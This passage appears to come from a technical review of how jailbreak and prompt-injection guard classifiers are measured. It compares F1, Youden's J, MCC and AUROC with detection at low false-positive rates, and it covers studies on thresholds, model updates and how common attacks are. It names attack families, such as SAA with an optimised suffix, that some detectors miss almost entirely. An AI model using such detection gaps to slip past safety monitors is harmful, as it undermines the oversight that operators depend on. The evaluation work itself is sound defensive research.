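$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi(1+\text{TPR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

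A guard that flags everything has a TPR and an FPR of 1, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). The table compares it with two invented guards. Guard A has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. Guard B flags fewer prompts, with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.005.

| F1 at a prevalence of | 50% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Guard B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Flags everything | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

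Guard A's F1 drops by more than two thirds from one column to the next, even though neither guard changes. A is clearly ahead on the balanced test but far behind when only 1% of prompts are attacks, because its false alarms then greatly outnumber the attacks it catches.

The F1 ranking in GuardSet-X also depends on half the posts being unsafe. If 1% of the Instagram posts were unsafe and every guard kept its recall and FPR, LLM Guard's F1 would fall from 0.77 to about 0.07. The first Llama Guard would fall only from 0.29 to 0.15 and so overtake it. These figures don't predict performance on a real platform, where most safe posts would be much easier to recognise than the ones in GuardSet-X.

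### Balanced accuracy, Youden's J and the Matthews correlation

Two common alternatives use only the TPR and FPR, so they don't change with prevalence. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of benign prompts let through:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1-\text{FPR})}{2}$$

Youden's J is the difference between the two rates:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

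Balanced accuracy is (1 + J) / 2, so the two always rank guards in the same order. A guard that flags at random or flags everything has a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Software that computes an "AUC" from a guard's labels, coded as zeros and ones, returns the balanced accuracy.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the guard's labels and the true ones. It ranges from −1 to 1, and random flagging gives about 0:

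$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Unlike F1, it uses all four counts. But it still depends on prevalence, which becomes visible if *q* stands for the share of all prompts that the guard flags:

$$\text{MCC} = J\,\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}$$

| | 50% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, guard A | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| MCC, guard B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
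| J, guard A | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| J, guard B | 0.595 | 0.595 | 0.595 |

J makes results from different test sets easier to compare, as long as the sets contain similar kinds of attacks and benign prompts. But it gives a percentage point of TPR the same weight as a point of FPR. At 1% prevalence, 10,000 prompts include 100 attacks. Guard A would catch 90 of them with 495 false alarms, and guard B would catch 60 with about 50. Guard A has the higher J, but a company might not accept about 445 more false alarms to catch 30 more attacks. Like F1, J also depends on the threshold. For example, the two Aegis guards have a J of 0.53 and 0.43 on the Instagram posts.

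HiveTrace's *Methodology* describes another measure that doesn't change with prevalence. On each dataset, HiveTrace's leaderboard scores a guard by the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts it catches and the share of safe prompts it lets through. A low value for either share lowers the score, and a guard that flags everything scores 0 because it lets no safe prompts through. The leaderboard doesn't publish sample sizes or confidence intervals, and HiveTrace warns that small differences in rank may not be statistically significant.

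J and F1 lead to different conclusions on GuardSet-X. The GuardSet-X paper reports that small guards can beat larger ones, based on average F1 across the domains. Llama Guard 3 1B scored 0.485 and the 8B version 0.423, while Granite Guardian 3B scored 0.774 and the 5B version 0.749. But in both pairs, the larger model has the higher J on all six social media platforms in the benchmark. On Instagram, Granite Guardian 3B flagged more than half of the safe posts, which lowered its J to 0.33, compared with 0.42 for the 5B version.

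Llama Guard 3 1B did no better than chance. It flagged 43.9% of the unsafe Instagram posts and 44.3% of the safe ones, and the two rates were nearly equal on the other platforms too. Flagging 44% of posts at random would give an F1 of 0.47 on a balanced test, almost exactly the guard's score. This looks more like a mistake in the set-up, such as a wrong prompt template, than a true measure of the model. In Meta's own English-language test, *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) reports considerably better F1 and FPR for a compressed version of this model than for GPT-4.

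### Checking published rates against each other

Recall and FPR also allow readers to check a published F1. A paper on NVIDIA's jailbreak detector shows why this is worth doing. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, compared two versions of the detector with four alternatives, including GPT-3.5 Turbo with a detection prompt. They chose F1 over accuracy because jailbreak datasets are imbalanced. These are the results for five of the detectors on the team's own test set:

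| Detector | Published F1 | Published FPR | Published share missed | Benign prompts implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (Snowflake embeddings) | 0.8333 | 0.0092 | 0.2188 | about 3,260 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.4518 | 0.1972 | 0.1219 | about 3,260 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0.2173 | 0.6745 | 0.0406 | about 3,260 |
| GELECTRA classifier | 0.2046 | 0.7199 | 0.0500 | about 3,260 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.2438 | 0.0313 | 0.1688 | about 51,000 |

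The last column is calculated from the reported metrics. If the test set has 320 jailbreaks, the share missed by each of the six detectors corresponds to a whole number of prompts. The random forest, for example, missed 70 and caught 250. Its F1 of 0.8333 then implies 30 false alarms, which at an FPR of 0.0092 implies about 3,260 benign prompts.

GPT-3.5's row can't be right, because all the detectors were tested on the same prompts. An FPR of 0.0313 on 3,260 benign prompts means about 102 false alarms. The model caught 266 jailbreaks and missed 54, so its F1 should be 532 / (532 + 102 + 54), or about 0.77.

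The FPR of 0.0313 is probably wrong. An F1 of 0.2438 would fit an FPR of about 49%, which is between the model's FPRs of 34% and 72% on the paper's two other datasets. Another table in the paper also lists 0.0313 as the FPR of a detector that looks up similar prompts in a database, so someone may have copied it into the wrong row.

The difference matters because Galinkin and Sablotny conclude that general-purpose models are still not very effective at identifying jailbreaks. With an FPR of 3%, GPT-3.5 would have caught more jailbreaks than their best detector and come within about six points of its F1, but with an FPR of 49% it would be useless as a filter. Readers would have noticed the error at once if the table had listed the number of false alarms, whether 102 or 1,596, next to the F1.

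Counts would also have clarified the size of the test set. The paper describes it as 20% of 17,085 prompts, which would be 316 jailbreaks and 3,101 others rather than 320 and 3,260.

GuardSet-X has similar problems. On the Instagram posts, the published FPRs of OpenAI's text-only moderation service and its newer "omni" service are identical in all 23 categories. Both are 24.7% for graphic violence, for example. The omni service's recall and F1 fit that figure, but the text-only service's recall and F1 imply an FPR of about 12%, so its FPRs were probably copied from the omni service's row.

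On queries about the EU's AI Act, all 19 guards have a higher average FPR than average recall. WildGuard flagged 73.6% of the unsafe queries and 91.9% of the safe ones. The safe queries may sound more alarming than the unsafe ones, but swapped labels or tables would be a simpler explanation. The problem is hard to see from F1 alone. Granite Guardian 3B did worse than chance, flagging 86.9% of the unsafe queries and 92.5% of the safe ones, yet these rates give an F1 of about 0.62.

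### Several operating points from severity levels

The GuardSet-X team could have recovered part of a ROC curve for Bedrock from its four confidence levels. Suppose a tester runs 100 unsafe and 1,000 safe prompts and gets these levels:

| Confidence level | Unsafe prompts | Safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| HIGH | 55 | 10 |
| MEDIUM | 20 | 20 |
| LOW | 10 | 70 |
| NONE | 15 | 900 |

Each filter strength then corresponds to one operating point:

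| Filter strength | Levels blocked | TPR | FPR | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | HIGH | 55% | 1% | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Medium | HIGH and MEDIUM | 75% | 3% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| High | HIGH, MEDIUM and LOW | 85% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The medium setting has the highest F1, while the high setting has the highest J. A benchmark that tests only one setting could therefore rank the service quite differently depending on which setting it uses. GuardSet-X says it kept default configurations, but its setup description doesn't name a filter strength for Bedrock.

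One run per prompt should be enough to get all three points, because AWS's current documentation lists the confidence level as a required field in a filter result. A tester can set the strength to "high", record the level for each prompt and apply the other two thresholds afterwards. The filter rates a prompt separately in each category. In AWS's example, a text gets HIGH for hate, LOW for insults and NONE for sexual content. To get one level per prompt, the tester can take the highest, which has the same drawbacks as taking the highest of OpenAI's category scores.

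Azure's content safety service returns severities, which a tester can also threshold, and Inan and colleagues tried six thresholds on them. Someone has to decide which severities to block, so a benchmark should state the threshold it used. Prompt Shields returns only true or false, so a tester can't vary its threshold.

*Qwen3Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, lists three labels. They allow two operating points because "controversial" can count as safe or as unsafe, and a benchmark should report both.

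Even two or three points on the curve make it easier to tell a poor guard from a good one with an unsuitable default. But if a service's lowest FPR is 3%, you can't tell from its levels how many attacks it would catch at 1%.

### Artificial Analysis: an average of three F1 scores

Artificial Analysis' 2026 comparison, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, also reduces every guard's output to safe or unsafe. The firm produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, which made several of the guards tested, but says it carried out the analysis independently. Each guard classified 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, and its headline score is the average of its F1 scores on the three sets.

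Each set counts equally, so that ToxicChat, with 5,083 prompts, doesn't dominate. But the sets differ greatly in prevalence. About 7% of the ToxicChat prompts are toxic, while 200 of the 450 XSTest prompts, or 44%, are unsafe. The same rates therefore produce very different F1 scores:

| | F1 on ToxicChat | F1 on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| TPR 90%, FPR 5% | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| TPR 90%, FPR 10% | 0.56 | 0.89 |
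| Flags everything | 0.13 | 0.62 |

Raising the FPR from 5% to 10% lowers a guard's score by about 14 points on ToxicChat but only three on XSTest. The same rise in FPR therefore lowers the average about five times as much on ToxicChat as on XSTest. This is odd because XSTest is the set Artificial Analysis uses to test whether guards block harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

The article partly makes up for this by plotting each guard's recall against its specificity (1 − FPR) on each dataset. Readers can use these charts to see whether one guard scores better than another on both measures or just flags more often. They can also choose a guard to suit their application, such as a restrictive one for a medical tool or a permissive one for a social platform. However, the published method doesn't specify whether Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label counts as safe or unsafe.

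The firm had less reason than the GuardSet-X team to use only labels. It ran every model except OpenAI's moderation service on its own servers, where it could have read the token probabilities, and OpenAI's service returns scores for each category. The firm also prompted two general-purpose models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, for a "score" alongside the label, but used only the label in its comparison. It is harder to get scores from guards that reason before answering, but for the others the firm could have added a ranking metric and shown which low F1 scores came from the threshold.

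## The Albany study: high AUROC with few attacks caught

Even a guard that ranks prompts well may have no threshold that catches many attacks without too many false alarms. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found extreme cases in *Beyond AUROC*, a November study from the University at Albany. One detector had an AUROC of 0.918 on a family of 500 attacks but caught only one of them when the team set its threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts.

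### The detectors and the threshold rule

The study covers four detectors that score each prompt using a chat model's internal signals. MTK compares the prompt's internal representation, layer by layer, with those of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts and scores how unusual the pattern is. GradSafe compares gradients, the changes that training on a prompt would make to the model. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states. The fourth detector, a linear probe, is a simple classifier trained on those states. The baseline, windowed perplexity, uses only the prompt's text.

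The team ran all five on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The twelve attack families include handwritten jailbreaks from the web, translations into Zulu, persuasive paraphrases and prompts that another language model had refined. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detectors.

The threshold depends only on benign prompts. For a set *C* of benign prompts with scores *s*(*x*) and a target false-positive rate α, it is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores:

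$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\left(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\right)$$

When a threshold is set on 1,000 benign prompts, about 50 of them score above it at a 5% target FPR, and about ten at a 1% target. In the main test, the team set thresholds on about 1,000 benign messages from ToxicChat and measured the actual FPR on 500 others.

### Results by attack family

These are MTK's results for six of the families at the 5% target. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the share of attacks caught.

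| Attack family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |
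| Jailbreaks from the web | 0.981, 96.3% | 0.982, 93.8% | 0.985, 93.8% | 0.936, 72.5% |
| Average of all 12 | 0.935, 57.0% | 0.962, 74.2% | 0.943, 60.8% | 0.912, 55.4% |

On Llama 2, AUROC was slightly higher for SAA than for PAIR, but MTK caught 11% of SAA attacks and 77% of PAIR attacks. The averages hide such gaps, which matter because an attacker can choose the attack family that a guard misses.

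SAA (simple adaptive attacks) puts a harmful request into a fixed template and adds an optimised string of characters. The 500 published prompts share one request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a second set with 850 different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% of these on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3. Without the added string, it caught 93.5% on Llama 2 and 96.9% on Llama 3.

The 100% detection rate for SAA on Mistral came from a lucky random seed in MTK's released settings; the median over 50 seeds was 30.3%. The seed affects, among other things, which reference prompts MTK uses. When the team redrew only those prompts, the detection rate still ranged from 0% to 100%.

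MTK's other detection gaps also depend on its reference prompts. When the team replaced 200 of the 800 malicious prompts with ones resembling SAA, SAA detection on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%. But average detection for the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7% on Llama 3 and from 47.2% to 9.5% on Mistral.

### The shape of the ROC curve

One minus the AUROC is the share of benign prompts that score higher than an attack, averaged over all attacks. For an AUROC of 0.918, that share is about 8%. If all the attacks have similar scores, the ROC curve stays near zero up to an FPR of about 8% and then rises almost vertically. In that case, a detector limited to a 5% FPR catches almost no attacks.

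The team measured such a jump for SAA on Llama 2. As the FPR went from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection rose from 11.4% to 100%. With 500 benign prompts and 500 attacks, this means that 11 more false alarms came with 443 more catches. Joining the measured points with straight lines gives an approximate area:

| FPR | TPR | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5.4% | rises from 0 to 11.4% | 0.003 |
| 5.4% to 7.6% | rises from 11.4% to 100% | 0.012 |
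| 7.6% to 100% | stays at 100% | 0.924 |
| Total | | 0.939 |

The total area is close to the published AUROC of 0.942. About 98% of that area comes from thresholds that flag more than 7.6% of benign prompts.

The same geometry limits what any AUROC can guarantee. Up to an FPR of α, the curve can't be higher than its value at α, and beyond that it can't be higher than 1. The area is therefore at most α·TPR + (1 − α), which gives

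$$\text{TPR at FPR } \alpha \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{\alpha}$$

| FPR limit | Highest AUROC possible with no attacks caught | AUROC that guarantees catching half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.9995 |

The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.987, which doesn't guarantee that it caught any attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The second version's AUROC of 0.998 guarantees that it caught at least about 80% of them at that rate.

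These are worst cases, and detectors usually do better. If the scores of attacks and benign prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.918 would catch about 55% of attacks at an FPR of 3.2%, which was MTK's FPR on Llama 3. Tehabsim and colleagues made a similar comparison and concluded that the gap reflects both the quality of the ranking and how the scores cluster around the threshold.

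### Detection at 1% FPR

No internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks at the 1% target, averaged over the twelve families. These are the results on Llama 3:

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Caught at 1% target | Caught at 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |
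| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |

MTK had the highest AUROC, but the linear probe caught more than twice as many attacks at the 1% target. MTK caught more at the 5% target, so the choice between them depends on how many false alarms a company will accept.

Perplexity's AUROC is barely better than chance, but at a 1% false positive rate its detection rate was 16.0%, almost matching MTK. Half of that 16.0% comes from SAA, where perplexity caught every attack because the added string is such unusual text. On Llama 2, perplexity beat MTK at the same false positive rate, with 17.1% against 12.5%.

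The 1% results are less precise than the 5% ones because only about ten benign prompts determine each threshold. The internal detectors' actual FPRs ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%. The averages also give a family with 19 prompts the same weight as one with 500. Tehabsim and colleagues warn against using the comparison to rank detectors, since they had to adapt some detectors to models the original developers hadn't used.

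### Thresholds that don't transfer

Researchers often calculate TPR at a fixed FPR by setting the threshold on the test set's own benign prompts, which guarantees the intended FPR on that test. But a company has to set its threshold on one set of prompts and use it on others. The Albany team tested this by setting thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy instructions written for training, and applying them to real user messages.

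| MTK with the Dolly threshold | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR on ToxicChat | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Multiple of the 5% target | 4.7 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

The FPR also exceeded the target in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model on WildChat, another collection of real messages. This happened mainly because real messages tended to score higher than Dolly prompts, not because there were few Dolly prompts. Chance alone would rarely push the FPR above about 9%, and thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK a lower FPR.

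A threshold that is too low also makes detection look better. MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama 2 with the Dolly threshold, but 57.0% with a threshold set on real messages. The higher figure is correct for the Dolly threshold, but a company using that threshold would also block almost a quarter of harmless ToxicChat messages.

Guards that read only the text have the same problem. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for a 1% FPR on the benign half of a prompt-injection dataset and then kept them for other benign texts:

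| Detector | Original prompts | Benign prompts from a jailbreak dataset | Emails and tables | Harmless prompts with trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's classifier | 1.0% | 1.3% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 1.0% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 1.0% | 19.6% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, asked to judge | 1.0% | 8.8% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last column is a deliberately hard test, but emails and tables are ordinary inputs for an AI assistant. The threshold for the larger Prompt Guard 2 was only 0.004. Most benign prompts in the original set must have scored almost zero, so a small rise in scores could push benign prompts over the threshold. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) also found large rises in FPR on altered inputs, which a single F1 score did not show.

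The Qwen judge had the opposite problem on documents with hidden instructions that hijack the model's task. It missed 80.5% of the attacks and flagged only 0.1% of the benign documents, even though its AUROC was 0.909. Biswas concludes that the ranking is intact and only the threshold is wrong. A lower threshold would probably help, but an AUROC of 0.909 doesn't by itself guarantee that the judge would catch any attacks at 1% FPR. Measuring the TPR at a threshold set on documents would show how many it catches.

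TPR at 1% FPR depends on the attacks as well as the benign prompts. Prompt Guard 2 86M caught 97.5% of attacks at 1% FPR in Meta's test but 46.8% in the original dataset used by Biswas. Anyone publishing a TPR at 1% FPR should therefore name both the attacks and the benign prompts used to measure it.

### Frozen thresholds after a model update

A threshold can also fail when the prompts stay the same. Detectors that read a model's internal signals depend on that model, and companies regularly replace their models. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on one version of a model, set the probes' thresholds for a 1% FPR, and ran the unchanged probes on the next version.

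They ran 18 tests covering 16 public updates. The FPR at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. These are the two most extreme cases:

| Update | FPR | Attacks caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 1.01% → 15.12% | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | fell by about 95% | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

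AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 tests. An update that adds the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but moves some prompts across the threshold. In most cases, changes in the average and spread of the benign scores were enough to explain the change in FPR.

Eight of the ten large increases came from the first nine tests, most of which replaced a base model with its chat version. A company is less likely to make that change than to move from one chat model to the next. In the nine tests that moved to a chat model's newer version or later training stage, the FPR doubled in two and fell sharply in one. The two groups also differed in how the team formatted the prompts, so the type of update may not fully explain the difference.

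Anyone who has the scores can easily fix the threshold. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model and reset the threshold, which brought the average FPR back to within 2% of its target in each of the first nine tests. This needs no new attacks or labels, but the stored prompts have to be benign. With a 1% target, ten high-scoring attacks among 1,000 stored prompts pushed the threshold so high that the probes caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

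### JailbreaksOverTime and a 0.1% limit

New attacks can lower detection even if the threshold still gives the right FPR. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. They chose an FPR limit of 0.1% because benign prompts far outnumber jailbreaks in practice. A 1% FPR produces 10,000 false alarms per million benign prompts, compared with 1,000 at 0.1%.

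| Detector | Caught at 1% FPR | Caught at 0.1% FPR | Caught at 0.1% FPR, last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 98.0% | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Weekly retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3% at the stricter limit. Human labels gave the same result as the detector's own. The figures for the detector trained once have a margin of error of two percentage points, so its further drop in the last month may be partly chance.

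These results are far better than those in the Albany study, but the test was easier in one respect. Most of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on one website, and popular templates recur throughout the year with different harmful questions. The retrained detector's TPR of 99.7% at 0.1% FPR did not carry over to AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks that were absent from the data. Of the prompts that had produced a harmful answer, it caught only 10% for AutoDAN and 14% for GCG.

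### The argument over AUROC

The case for reporting TPR at a low FPR comes from computer security, and the Albany team cites an influential version of it from another field. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that try to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. They object that AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, including those above 50%, where no one would use the attack.

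One attack that Carlini and colleagues tested was right 60% of the time on a balanced set, which is better than guessing, but its TPR was no better than chance at any FPR below 20% and was zero at 0.1% FPR. They recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR and the full ROC curve on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the region near zero. They prefer TPR and FPR to precision and recall because prevalence is often unknown.

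The argument also applies to jailbreak guards, although the consequences of errors differ. In membership inference, confidently identifying even a few people breaches their privacy, so a low TPR can be enough. A guard needs both a low FPR and a high TPR to be useful. Apple's tests of reasoning models showed the same conflict between overall performance and recall at 1% FPR.

AUROC has a better claim when no one knows yet how a detector will be used. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, showed that it measures the expected cost of errors under two assumptions: all trade-offs between misses and false alarms are equally likely, and the user adjusts the share of flagged inputs to the trade-off. They give an example with two models, where a lower cost is better:

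| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Expected cost, threshold fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Expected cost, share flagged adjusted to the trade-off | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model A is better for a user who adjusts the threshold, and model B for one who keeps the default. But the assumption that users adjust the threshold rarely fits jailbreak guards, which must raise few false alarms. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* also points out that the classifier with the highest AUROC may not be best under specific conditions, a criticism that applies to any single-number metric.

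Tehabsim and colleagues keep AUROC as a secondary metric, and their data show why it is useful. On Llama 3, both HiddenDetect and MTK caught almost no SAA attacks at the 5% target. HiddenDetect's AUROC on these attacks was 0.090, so it ranked most of them below most benign prompts, and a somewhat lower threshold wouldn't help. MTK's AUROC was 0.918, so it might catch many more attacks if a few more false alarms were allowed.

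### Measuring a label-only guard's false alarms

A company can measure a label-only guard's FPR by running its own benign prompts through the guard and counting the flags. The vendor's published FPR can't replace this measurement, because the vendor set the threshold on other prompts. The sample needs to be fairly large, because a guard that flags none of 300 benign prompts could still have a true FPR of about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign prompts with no flags.

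However, the company can't adjust the guard's FPR. If it wants 1% and measures 4%, it has no threshold to raise. It could require a second guard to confirm each flag, but this would also let through any attack that the second guard misses. If the FPR is 0.2%, the company can't accept more false positives in order to catch more attacks. Guards with several strength settings, such as Amazon's, offer a few FPRs to choose from.

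Repeating the count on the same stored prompts can also reveal when a vendor has changed the guard. Shire and Kim tested such a count on their probes, across many layers of the models in their first group of updates. It detected 93.6% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC detected 1.9%. The count raised a false alarm in 11.4% of the other cases. It works for any guard because it uses only labels. But a company that finds a change in a label-only guard has to ask the vendor to fix it or switch to another product.

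## PIDS-Bench and the eBay study: rare attacks, precision and cost

A guard's precision depends on its TPR, its FPR and how common attacks are in the traffic it screens. Attacks are probably rare in most real traffic but often make up half of a test set or more, so precision and AUPRC can be much higher in a test than in use. Expected cost is often a better basis for choosing a guard. It combines the two error rates with the prevalence of attacks and the cost of each type of error, and it can also be calculated for label-only guards.

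### Precision when attacks are rare

If π is the prevalence, the attacks that a guard flags make up π × TPR of all prompts, and its false alarms make up (1 − π) × FPR. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two, which is Bayes' rule applied to a guard:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The arithmetic is easier with odds, meaning the number of attacks per benign prompt:

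$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

So a flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is an attack by TPR/FPR, whatever the odds were before.

Shire and Kim's benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, *PIDS-Bench*, shows how much the starting odds matter. They fine-tuned two small language models as detectors, and both had an F1 above 0.98 on a test set in which 53% of the prompts were attacks. They then calculated the precision that the same detectors would have if attacks were rarer:

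| Prevalence | DeBERTa-v3 | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

All three DeBERTa figures correspond to a TPR/FPR ratio of about 75. If one prompt in 100 is an attack, the odds that a prompt is an attack are 1/99 before a flag and 75/99 after it, which is a precision of 0.43. DistilBERT's ratio is about 39, mainly because it produces roughly twice as many false alarms.

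For at least half of the flagged inputs to be attacks, TPR/FPR must be at least 99 at a prevalence of 1 in 100, and 999 at 1 in 1,000. Even a guard that catches every attack therefore needs an FPR of no more than about 1% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. This supports the 0.1% limit that Piet and colleagues chose for their jailbreak detector.

Computer security has faced this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from break-ins. Even a detector that catches every break-in needs an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its TPR to 70% reduces precision only to 58%, but raising its FPR to 1 in 1,000 reduces precision to about 2%, even if it still catches every break-in. Axelsson concluded that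 the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such detectors.

Axelsson's main worry was that a security officer would learn to ignore the alarms. That worry doesn't apply to a guard that blocks prompts automatically, and a guard with an FPR of 1.3% blocks 1.3% of honest prompts whether attacks are common or rare. Low precision does more damage if the company reviews flags by hand or suspends the accounts of flagged users.

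The calculation also assumes that the FPR from the test applies to the company's own benign prompts. DeBERTa's FPR was about 1.3% on ordinary prompts but 31.4% on 872 harmless prompts about security, AI instructions and similar topics. Shire and Kim took these 872 prompts from public collections. If such prompts made up 5% of a company's benign traffic, the overall FPR would be about 2.8%, and precision when one prompt in 100 is an attack would fall from 43% to 26%.

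A higher threshold wouldn't solve this, because in one training run the detector gave 32% of its hard benign test prompts a score of at least 0.9. Retraining on 419 similar harmless prompts lowered the FPR from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts that Shire and Kim had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on those from public collections. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a similar gap for Anthropic's guards, which flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from a general exam and 26.05% of those from a more difficult one.

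### How common are attacks in real traffic?

Shire and Kim call a rate of one attack per 1,000 prompts realistic but cite no measurement to support it. Good measurements are hard to find, even though researchers have published millions of real conversations.

Most jailbreak counts depend on an automatic classifier that detects something other than jailbreaks. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, studied more than two million conversations and counted a message as a jailbreak attempt if its toxicity score was above 0.5. This rule includes plain insults and misses polite jailbreaks. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, reports the share of messages that OpenAI's moderation service flags, but 88.5% of the toxic user messages are sexual. *WildChat* also counts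 some well-known jailbreak prompts, including "4chan user", which appears 408 times, or about once in 2,500 conversations. A count of known templates, however, leaves out every attack written from scratch.

*ToxicChat* (2023) labels jailbreaks separately from toxicity in its 10,166 real prompts, which helps. But benchmarks often merge the two labels into a single safe/unsafe verdict. An audit in *CourtGuard* (2026) found that merging them can cause systematic disagreements, especially when the chatbot refused the jailbreak.

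Public collections may also overstate the rate. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) reports that jailbreak attempts are typically more common on anonymous public platforms, where WildChat and similar collections come from, than on commercial ones. For prompt injection, the relevant traffic includes web pages and emails. Google's security team searched public web pages for common injection phrases, had Gemini classify the matches and then checked them by hand. The team notes that the search could miss less common phrases. The share of web pages that contain an injection is also different from the share of an assistant's inputs that contain one.

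A company can't simply use its own guard's flag rate as the prevalence either. If a guard flags a share *q* of all traffic, then *q* = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, and solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{q-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a guard with a TPR of 98% flags 2% of traffic. The prevalence is about 0.7% if the guard's FPR is 1.3%, but only about 0.1% if its FPR is 1.9%. An error of 0.6 percentage points in the FPR can therefore change the estimated prevalence sevenfold.

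Labelling a random sample by hand avoids this problem but takes a lot of work. Ten attacks among 10,000 random prompts would suggest a prevalence of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Measuring precision directly, by labelling a random sample of the flagged prompts, takes less work. This also works for label-only guards, although it doesn't measure how many attacks they missed.

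Until better measurements exist, it makes sense to report precision at several prevalences, as Shire and Kim do. Readers can also calculate precision for any prevalence if a benchmark publishes TPR and FPR.

### eBay's test with 88% attacks

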